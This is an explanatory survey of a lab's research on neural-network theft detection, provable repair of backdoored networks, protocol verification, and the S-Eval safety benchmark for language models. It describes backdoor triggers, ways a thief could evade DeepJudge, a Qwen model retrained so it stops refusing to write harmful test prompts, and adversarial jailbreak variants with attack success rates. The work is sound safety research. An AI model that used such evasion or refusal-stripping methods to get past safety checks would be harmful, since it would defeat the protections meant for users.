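Jialuo Chen, the second author of RobOT, led a project that used adversarial examples as evidence that a neural network had been stolen. Someone who gets hold of a network can disguise it by training it a little more (fine-tuning) or by deleting its weakest connections and retraining it (pruning). Someone who can only send it queries can train an imitation on its answers (extraction). Owners can protect a network with a watermark, a secret response or signature, but adding one means interfering with the training. In *Copy, Right?* (2021), Chen, Wang and colleagues proposed DeepJudge, a test that works on a finished network. They presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022, and their co-authors included Dawn Song of UC Berkeley.

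DeepJudge makes adversarial examples that lie just across the decision boundary of the owner's network. A copy inherits much of that boundary, so it tends to make the same mistakes, while an independently trained network gets most of the examples right. The robustness distance is the difference in accuracy on these examples between the owner's network and the suspect network. If the owner's network gets 2% right and the suspect gets 94%, the distance is 0.92. A second measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, compares the probabilities that the two networks give to each label.

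Both measures need only the suspect model's outputs. Four other measures compare the activity of individual neurons or whole layers, which requires access to the suspect model's internals. For these, DeepJudge searches for inputs that push one neuron at a time to extreme values.

To set a threshold for each measure, the group trained independent networks and calculated a lower bound on their typical distance from the owner's network. They then reduced the bound by 10% for the two output measures and by 40% for the other four. A suspect that falls below a threshold gets one vote, and DeepJudge calls it a copy if more than half of the available measures vote that way. On CIFAR10, where the owner's network had an accuracy of 84.8%, the averages for the two output measures were:

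| Suspect | Accuracy | Robustness distance | Jensen-Shannon distance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned in all layers | 79.9% | 0.192 | 0.162 | Copy |
| Pruned by 60% | 81.1% | 0.318 | 0.233 | Copy |
| Extracted with Knockoff | 74.4% | 0.715 | 0.436 | Copy |
| Extracted with ESA | 67.1% | 0.144 | 0.249 | Copy |
| Extracted with JBA | 40.3% | 0.497 | 0.541 | Not a copy |
| Trained independently on the same data | 84.2% | 0.920 | 0.603 | Not a copy |
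| *Threshold* | | 0.816 | 0.537 | |

The JBA copy went undetected because it got only one of two votes, missing the second by 0.004. Chen and colleagues argued that a copy this inaccurate is hardly a threat. They also found that watermarks did badly against extraction. The owner's network responded to its secret inputs 100% of the time, but the extracted copies did so less than 1% of the time.

The study covered four datasets, one of them spoken commands, and more than 300 networks, the largest with about 34 million parameters. The method falsely accused none of the independent networks, but its thresholds were based on those same networks, so this is weak evidence that it avoids false accusations. This hardly matters for fine-tuned and pruned copies, which were far below the thresholds, but extracted copies were closer to them. On spoken commands, copies extracted with Knockoff had an average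 robustness distance of 0.618, compared with about 0.82 for independent networks and a threshold of 0.727.

A thief who knows about DeepJudge can also defeat the tests that use only outputs, either by training the stolen network on adversarial examples or by fine-tuning it on DeepJudge's own test cases if they leak. If the test cases leak, the owner can generate new ones. The measures that use the network's internals are harder to defeat, but a thief is unlikely to hand those internals over, so the owner might need a court order to get them.

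### Repair, with and without a proof

RobOT improves a network by retraining it, which can change its behaviour on any input. Repair is meant to remove a known fault without changing the network's other behaviour. In *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020), Guoliang Dong, Sun, Wang and others proposed using verification to repair a network so that it "always behaves correctly with respect to a desirable property".

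The later tools rely on a verification technique called linear relaxation. Many networks use neurons that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero, so a graph of output against input bends at zero. A verifier replaces this graph with two straight lines, one above it and one below. If a neuron's input $z$ lies between −1 and 3, for example, the upper line is $3(z+1)/4$. Straight lines are easy to combine across layers, so the verifier can bound the network's output for a whole range of inputs at once. The bounds are always valid but can be loose. At $z = 0$ the upper line gives 0.75, while the true output is 0, and errors like this build up over many layers.

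*VeRe* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses these bounds to estimate which neurons are most worth changing, then adjusts them. The team tested it on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network give a label the attacker has chosen. VeRe cut the attacks' success rate from 98.47% to 0.38% on average and lowered the networks' ordinary performance by 0.9%. It also succeeded on all 36 safety repair tasks, and the repairs generalised to 99.87% of further cases on average. VeRe used verification to find the fault but did not prove anything about the repaired network.

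Chi, Ma and colleagues presented *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* at ICSE 2025. Later that year, Ma, Wang and colleagues presented *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* at the security conference CCS. It introduced ProRepair, which does give a proof.

ProRepair treats a network as two parts. The early layers turn an input into a list of numbers called features, and the last layers turn the features into a label. Earlier provable methods changed the last layers, which often damaged the network's decisions about everything else. ProRepair leaves those layers alone and changes the features of the faulty input:

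1. It draws a small box around the current features and uses linear relaxation to check whether the last layers give the correct output everywhere in the box.
2. If the check fails, it moves the box towards features that look better and tries again.
3. Once a box passes, it trains the early layers to bring the faulty input's features close to the centre of the box.

The paper's first theorem states that if the features end up within the box's radius of the centre, the repaired network gives the correct output for that input.

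Proving this for a single input is of limited value, because anyone can check one input by running the network. In the main backdoor experiments, the group gave ProRepair 50 poisoned images at a time. It corrected all 50 in every setting within 2.3 seconds, on networks as large as ResNet18 and VGG16, while the earlier provable methods took minutes or hours. The proof doesn't cover other images with the same trigger, and the repaired networks classified 29% to 98% of those correctly, depending on the network, dataset and attack.

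A proof is more valuable when the property covers a region containing infinitely many inputs, because nobody could check them one by one. ProRepair handles regions in which each input value has a lower and an upper limit. It looks for the input in the region that seems to break the property most badly, repairs the network at that point and then tries to verify the whole region. If this fails, it cuts the region in two and continues with the parts. It chooses where to cut by multiplying the width of each input value's range by that value's estimated influence on the output. The second theorem states that any network ProRepair returns satisfies every property over that property's whole region. The theorem does not guarantee that ProRepair will find such a network, and ProRepair stops once it has more than 10,000 parts to process.

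The best-known test used ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. The group tried to repair 36 of them that broke a rule: when an intruder is far away and much slower, the network must not rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice. ProRepair repaired all 36, taking 0.9 to 21 seconds each, while APRNN, the best earlier method, repaired eight. But a network that always advised "clear of conflict" would also satisfy the rule, so it matters whether the repaired networks still give good advice in other situations. The group could not measure their accuracy because the ACAS Xu training and test data are not public.

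For images, the regions were small. On CIFAR10, ProRepair succeeded in 41 of 50 attempts when 160 of an image's 3,072 values could vary, whereas APRNN could handle at most nine varying values. On MNIST, ProRepair succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts when all 784 pixels could vary, but only by 0.001. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, in which case neighbouring shades in an ordinary greyscale image are about 0.004 apart, so the region contains no other ordinary image. The networks in these experiments were also much smaller than ResNet18; one for MNIST had three layers of 100 neurons. Ma and colleagues say that the verifier limits ProRepair, which can't return a repair that the verifier can't confirm.

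Jianan Ma is also an author of *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which applies provable repair to individual discrimination, the fault Wang's fairness tests looked for in 2020.

### Security protocols and Alipay's identity system

The lab also kept verifying ordinary software. According to DBLP, its papers include a formal definition of a programming language for industrial controllers (2023) and a method for proving that concurrent systems are secure (2025).

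A security protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, for example to prove who someone is or to agree on a secret key. Programs that verify protocols need a formal model, and writing one takes expertise, as it did for the systems in Wang's thesis. In *LLM-Aided Automatic Modeling for Security Protocol Verification* (ICSE 2025), Ziyu Mao, Wang, Sun and two others use a language model to help write the formal model.

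Mao, then a master's student in the lab, also led an analysis of a system already in use, working with Xiaolin Ma, a PhD student in the lab, and other colleagues. The work appeared as *Securing Millions of Decentralized Identities in Alipay Super App* in the industry track of ASE 2025. With an ordinary account, a company's server confirms who the user is. In a decentralised identity system, users hold their own cryptographic keys, and an organisation can issue them signed statements, such as proof of age, that others can check. Alipay's system is more complicated because Alipay is a "super app", in which other companies run their own small programs.

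*A Formal Security Analysis of IIFAA DID in Super Apps* (2025), on the website of the web standards body W3C, appears to describe the same project. IIFAA is the industry alliance whose identity standard Alipay uses. The analysts first built a symbolic model of the system, which represents messages as formulas and treats encryption as unbreakable. An attacker in such a model can typically intercept, replay and alter messages, but needs the key to read encrypted ones. The analysts adapted the attacker's powers to super apps. They then derived five security goals from the IIFAA standard and W3C documents, and checked them with Tamarin, a protocol verifier. Tamarin searches for a sequence of steps that breaks a goal. If it finishes, it returns either an attack or a proof that the model allows none, however many times people run the protocol. The analysts identified three potential risks and recommended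 ways to strengthen the system.

This kind of proof is much stronger than the results for the water plant, because it covers everything the model allows and the model comes from a written design rather than four days of data. The proof can still miss a mistake in Alipay's code that the model leaves out. The work was not an independent audit, since seven of the ASE paper's nine authors had an Ant affiliation.

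The same month, Hangzhou hosted the 2025 edition of ICFEM, a formal methods conference where Wang had published as a doctoral student. He co-chaired its programme committee and edited the proceedings with Étienne André and Naijun Zhan.

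## Safety evaluation of large language models, 2023 to 2026

The first paper on large language models that DBLP lists for Wang is *Prompting Frameworks for Large Language Models*, a survey from November 2023. A prompting framework is software that manages the exchange between a language model and the people or programs that use it. Xiaoxia Liu is the first of the survey's eight authors and Wang is the second. According to IS2 Lab's home page, *Certifiable Security for Intelligent System*, Liu gave an invited talk on the survey at the AGI Leap Summit in March 2024, and the survey won the summit's best paper award.

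The group's main work on language models is S-Eval, a safety benchmark that uses a fixed set of prompts and a scoring method to measure how often a model gives harmful answers. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) posted the paper, *S-EVAL*, in May 2024 and published it at ISSTA, a software testing conference, in 2025. Xiaohan Yuan of Zhejiang University is the first author, Dongxia Wang is the corresponding author and Jingyi Wang is the last of twelve authors, five of whom work at Alibaba.

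### How S-Eval works

The fairness tests of 2020 found a fault when a model gave different labels to two inputs that should have received the same one. Open-ended answers are harder to check. Some evaluators search for stock refusal phrases, but a model may begin with "I'm sorry" and then give the harmful answer. Human reviewers are more accurate but too slow for hundreds of thousands of answers. S-Eval therefore uses a language model to judge the answers, and another to write the prompts.

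The prompts follow a taxonomy with eight "risk dimensions": crime, hate speech, physical and mental health, ethics, data privacy, cybersecurity, extremism, and bad advice on finance, medicine or law. Yuan and colleagues took the common concerns from governments' policies and companies' terms of use, then used work in sociology and criminology to divide them into a tree with up to four levels and 102 end points. For example, one branch runs from ethics through science ethics to "Destruction of Humanity", and another from crime through economic crimes to tax evasion.

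The prompt writer is a version of Alibaba's Qwen-14B-Chat that the group retrained to stop it refusing to write test prompts. It can write a prompt from the definition of a risk, draw on a store of related web material, or reword an existing prompt to make the harmful purpose less obvious. In a trial on the crime dimension, GPT-4 refused 80% of requests to write test prompts, and only 12.3% of the requests produced a usable one. The original Qwen model produced a usable prompt for 19.0% of requests, and the retrained model did so for 82.8%.

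A filter then removes near-duplicates and prompts that seem too harmless. To find the harmless prompts, S-Eval has several language models answer each one, and the judge scores its confidence that each answer is safe from 0 to 1. S-Eval drops the prompt if the average score is 0.95 or more. Scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 would eliminate a prompt, but changing the last score to 0.60 would lower the average to about 0.86 and keep the prompt.

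This process produced 20,000 basic prompts, half in Chinese and half in English. The prompt writer also turned each one into ten adversarial versions, which use known tricks to get past a model's safety training. This brought the total to 220,000 prompts.

The judge is another retrained copy of Qwen-14B-Chat. Its training data consisted of 100,000 answers from ten models, which GPT-4 labelled as safe or unsafe and specialists then reviewed. For each new answer, the judge gives a label, a confidence score and a short explanation. If $J(p, r_p)$ is 1 when the judge labels the model's answer $r_p$ to prompt $p$ as safe and 0 otherwise, the safety score over a set of basic prompts $P$ is

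$$SS = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} J(p, r_p)$$

A model that refuses six of ten prompts, answers one harmlessly and answers three harmfully scores 70%. A refusal counts the same as a careful and useful answer, and an insult counts the same as instructions for a weapon. For adversarial prompts, the group reports the attack success rate, the share of answers that the judge labels unsafe.

### Scores from 2024

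Yuan and colleagues tested 21 models, all from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. They used a sample of 1,000 basic prompts in each language, with the ten adversarial versions of each. They also ran the models on older benchmarks such as AdvBench, a set of 520 handwritten requests. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

| Model | S-Eval safety score, Chinese | S-Eval safety score, English | AdvBench safety score, English | S-Eval attack success rate, English |
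|---|---|---|---|---|
| ErnieBot-4.0 (Baidu) | 79.7 | 87.6 | 99.8 | 46.4 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat (Meta) | not tested | 85.1 | 99.6 | 34.4 |
| Qwen-72B-Chat (Alibaba) | 73.1 | 71.5 | 98.7 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (OpenAI) | 57.7 | 60.0 | 97.5 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 54.0 | 52.0 | 98.9 | 33.2 |
| Gemini-1.0-Pro (Google) | 53.9 | 41.9 | 94.2 | 58.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | not tested | 34.2 | 49.6 | 63.8 |

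ErnieBot's lead may come from a separate filter that Baidu runs around the model, in which case the score measures the whole product rather than the model alone. Adversarial prompts in English raised ErnieBot's rate of harmful answers from 12.4% to 46.4%, so any such filter seems to have helped much less against them. GPT-4-Turbo's rate fell from 40.0% on the basic prompts to 32.8% on the adversarial ones, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it to recognise the better-known tricks.

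Within each of three model families, safety rose with model size but fell at the largest size. Yuan and colleagues inferred a threshold beyond which a bigger model may be no safer. LLaMA-2's safety fell clearly, from 85.1% with 13 billion parameters to 77.2% with 70 billion. Qwen's fell by only two points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 prompts.

They also concluded that randomness in how a model picks its words makes it less safe. But they tested this only on prompts that the model had answered safely with the randomness turned off, so the score started at 100% and could only fall. The test would have missed any prompts for which more randomness turned a harmful answer into a safe one.

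### Is S-Eval harder, or just more selective?

Nearly every model scored lower on S-Eval than on all four older benchmarks, and the scores were more spread out. The one exception was LLaMA-2-13B-Chat in English, which scored 85.1% on S-Eval and 84.6% on Flames, a set of deliberately adversarial prompts. Yuan and colleagues took the lower, more spread-out scores as evidence that S-Eval reflects the models' safety better. But some of the difference comes from the filter, which had already removed the prompts that models answered safely. Removing these prompts helps to separate safer models from less safe ones, but it also lowers the average score.

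In the trial on crime prompts, the group filtered all three writers' prompts in the same way and tested them on five models. The average safety score was 75.1% on GPT-4's prompts and 63.1% on the retrained writer's, so the retrained writer does produce harder prompts, and the filter is not the only reason for the low scores. GPT-4o's score of 52% still doesn't mean that it gave harmful answers to half of the risky questions people actually asked it.

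Outsiders may also get different scores because the public release of IS2 Lab's *S-Eval* (2024) mixes only a few high-risk prompts with low-risk ones. This is for safety reasons, according to the benchmark's repository.

### How good is the judge?

To check the judge, the group had people label 1,000 Chinese and 1,000 English answers. The group measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of safe answers a method labels correctly and the share of unsafe answers it labels correctly.

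| Method | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| S-Eval's judge | 92.23% | 88.23% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 78.00% | 72.36% |
| LLaMA-Guard-2 (Meta's safety classifier) | 76.23% | 69.32% |
| Matching phrases of refusal | 74.12% | 70.19% |

In English, the judge caught 84% of the unsafe answers, compared with 41% for LLaMA-Guard-2. The judge's balanced accuracy implies that it also flagged about 8% of the safe ones. With those error rates, a model that answered half of the prompts safely would score about 54%.

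False alarms matter more when a single unsafe answer among several counts as a failure. Yuan and colleagues also counted how often at least one of a prompt's ten adversarial versions succeeded, and the average in English was 95.6%. If the judge wrongly flagged 8% of safe answers at random, a model that gave ten safe answers would still fail this test more than half the time. The real effect is probably smaller, because the judge rated nearly all of some models' answers on AdvBench as safe, so it seems to make few mistakes with plain refusals.

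All 2,000 answers in the accuracy test came from one model, Qwen-7B-Chat. The judge is also a Qwen model, and its training data included answers from Qwen models. The judge may therefore be less accurate on models that write differently, or more lenient towards other Qwen models.

Yuan and colleagues offered two checks against bias. The first was that at least three of the four methods agreed on 88.5% of the Chinese answers and 83.7% of the English ones. This is weak support, because at least three of four coin flips would match 62.5% of the time. The second check is better. Across 12 models' answers to the English prompts, the safety scores from the judge and from LLaMA-Guard-2, Meta's classifier, had a correlation of 0.92. There is no obvious reason why LLaMA-Guard-2 would be biased towards Qwen, so strong favouritism in the English rankings is unlikely. But the correlation shows only that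 the two methods rank models similarly, not that either method's scores are accurate, and LLaMA-Guard-2 missed more than half of the unsafe English answers in the accuracy test.

In October 2025, Alibaba's security team and the IS2 Lab released *Octopus*, a judge that uses a newer Qwen model than the original judge and trains only on S-Eval data. They compared it with other judges by F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe answers a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On S-Eval's own test set, Octopus scored 90.3 and MD-Judge-v0.2, the strongest rival overall, scored 69.2. MD-Judge scored higher on all three outside test sets, averaging 84.8 against 82.8, though its training data included part of one of them. Octopus is a competent general judge, but most of its lead on S-Eval probably comes from having learned S-Eval's particular definition of harm. The same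 could be true of the original judge's lead over LLaMA-Guard-2.

Yuan and colleagues also report that their industrial partner, Alibaba, uses S-Eval to test several language models that serve millions of users. This suggests that the system is practical to run at scale, but it is little evidence of accuracy, especially as Alibaba employees helped to build it.

### Needless refusals

S-Eval does not measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. A program that refused every prompt would get a perfect score, and one that wrote nonsense might too. When the group translated the prompts into Korean, ChatGLM3-6B, a small Chinese model, scored highest of the ten models because its answers were often irrelevant or repetitive. Yuan and colleagues noticed this and remarked that poor command of a language can prevent harmful answers by accident.

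Other tests do cover refusals. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes 450 prompts that pair harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar requests that are unsafe. A model has to tell them apart, so it can't do well by refusing everything. Recent models do well on this test. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores from November 2025, and all six models with XSTest results scored at least 0.95 out of 1.

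The same table shows how much a safety score depends on the choice of prompts. xAI's Grok-4 scored 0.92 on the prompt set SimpleSafetyTests and 0.40 on another, HarmBench.

### Later versions of S-Eval

The lab announced a new leaderboard along with Octopus in October 2025. The older one, IS2 Lab's *S-Eval Leaderboard* (2024), includes a reasoning model from August 2025 with a safety score of 91.2%, higher than any of the 2024 results. The model's weakest areas were data privacy (80.0%) and advice on finance, medicine and law (80.8%). If other recent models score as high, the original prompts will soon be too easy to show which of the best models is safer.

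Yuan and colleagues designed S-Eval so that they could keep it difficult, either by filtering the prompts again using safer models or by having the prompt writer make old prompts subtler. After either change, scores from different versions would no longer be comparable. The group has since extended the evaluation to 29 models and added a defence meant to reduce the risks found.

Recent models still differ widely on some other benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gives scores of 0.93 for GPT-5, 0.79 for a Qwen3 model and 0.48 for DeepSeek's R1.

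### Choosing examples for repair

Developers need to remove harmful behaviour once a test has exposed it. The lab had already worked on repairing smaller neural networks, and RobOT had addressed which tests are worth retraining on. Xuran Li and Jingyi Wang (2025) took up a similar question in *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair*.

They tried to make four language models less toxic, using an existing collection of training examples rather than S-Eval. The repair methods were:

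- continuing to train the model on acceptable text (known as DAPT),
- training it on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and
- retraining only the layers most responsible for the fault (IRepair).

DAPT and IRepair each had a second version with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which made five methods in all.

For each method, Li and Wang compared training on all the examples with training on half of them, chosen in different ways. Their own way of choosing, SAPS, converts each example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar examples into clusters, and keeps the half of each cluster furthest from the centre. They expected these unusual examples to teach the model more than typical ones.

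The best results came from GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Its toxicity score was 44.8% before repair. DAPT lowered it to 12.8% with all the examples, 26.9% with a random half and 11.3% with the half that SAPS chose. Using fewer examples also did less damage to the model's general ability to predict text. SAPS took at most ten seconds to choose the examples, while one of the more elaborate selection methods took over three and a half hours in one case, longer than the repair itself.

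Li and Wang concluded that SAPS gives the best overall balance, but its advantage over random choice is uneven. SAPS led to lower toxicity than a random half of the examples in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and repair method. On Pythia, the largest model, with 2.8 billion parameters, it did so for only one of the five repair methods. DAPT with the drift penalty made GPT-Neo slightly more toxic whenever it used only half of the examples, regardless of how Li and Wang chose them.

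Much of this variation could be noise, because the toxicity scores come from only 50 prompts and repeated runs often differed by ten percentage points or more. A result that Li and Wang interpreted as saturation also looks like noise. Using DAPT with the drift penalty on GPT-2 XL, they measured how much of the full-data improvement SAPS achieved as they gave it more examples. The figure was 132% with 50% of the examples, 72% with 70%, and 50% with 90%. They suggested that the extra examples were redundant or harmful. But the figure is 100% by definition with all the examples, so the last 10% of them would have had to double the improvement.

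The main results table gives 115% for the same 50% case, but the paper's formula gives 132%. The table seems to compare all the GPT-2 XL results with the full-data result of a different repair method. This discrepancy doesn't affect the toxicity scores.

The four models are also small and old by current standards, and Li and Wang acknowledge that the findings may not extend to much larger models or to faults other than toxicity. Unlike ProRepair's work on small networks, the study does not prove that a repaired model will produce the intended outputs.

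DBLP's March 2026 listing includes two more language-model papers from that year. *A2R*, which Li wrote as first author with Wang, Yuan and Wenhai Wang, is about making language models more reliable. *Efficient Function Orchestration for Large Language Models* is about coordinating the external functions that a model calls. Its first author is Liu, who led the 2023 survey, and Jun Sun is among the co-authors.

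### Published views on AI safety

Wang's views on safety appear mostly in his lab's descriptions of its work. IS2 Lab's research page introduces its AI work with a quotation from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start the company Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever wanted AI to be "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'". Technology companies use "trust and safety" to mean keeping abuse and harmful content off their platforms.

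The lab argues more modestly that because AI systems consist mostly of software, engineers should assure their quality as they would for other important software, by systematically testing, verifying and repairing them. On the page, it lists robustness, fairness, copyright and safety as the qualities to check, and says this work will help companies and others recognise and manage the risks. It also mentions certification as a goal on its home page. For its work on conventional software, the lab cites the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who thought formal methods should make clear what a proof of correctness assumes.

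The comparison with nuclear safety fits ProRepair better than S-Eval. ProRepair can prove that a small network obeys a rule for every input in a region, which is the kind of assurance engineers of dangerous systems look for. S-Eval is much closer to trust and safety work, since most of its prompts concern topics like hate speech, crime and private data. Even its "Destruction of Humanity" entry only tests what a model writes when asked about the subject, and can't show whether an AI system would act dangerously on its own.

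In the S-Eval paper, Yuan, Wang and their co-authors call for rigorous safety testing before developers release a language model. They don't say who should enforce this or what score would be good enough. The lab's home and research pages don't discuss regulation either. Apart from the Sutskever quotation, these pages give no view on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
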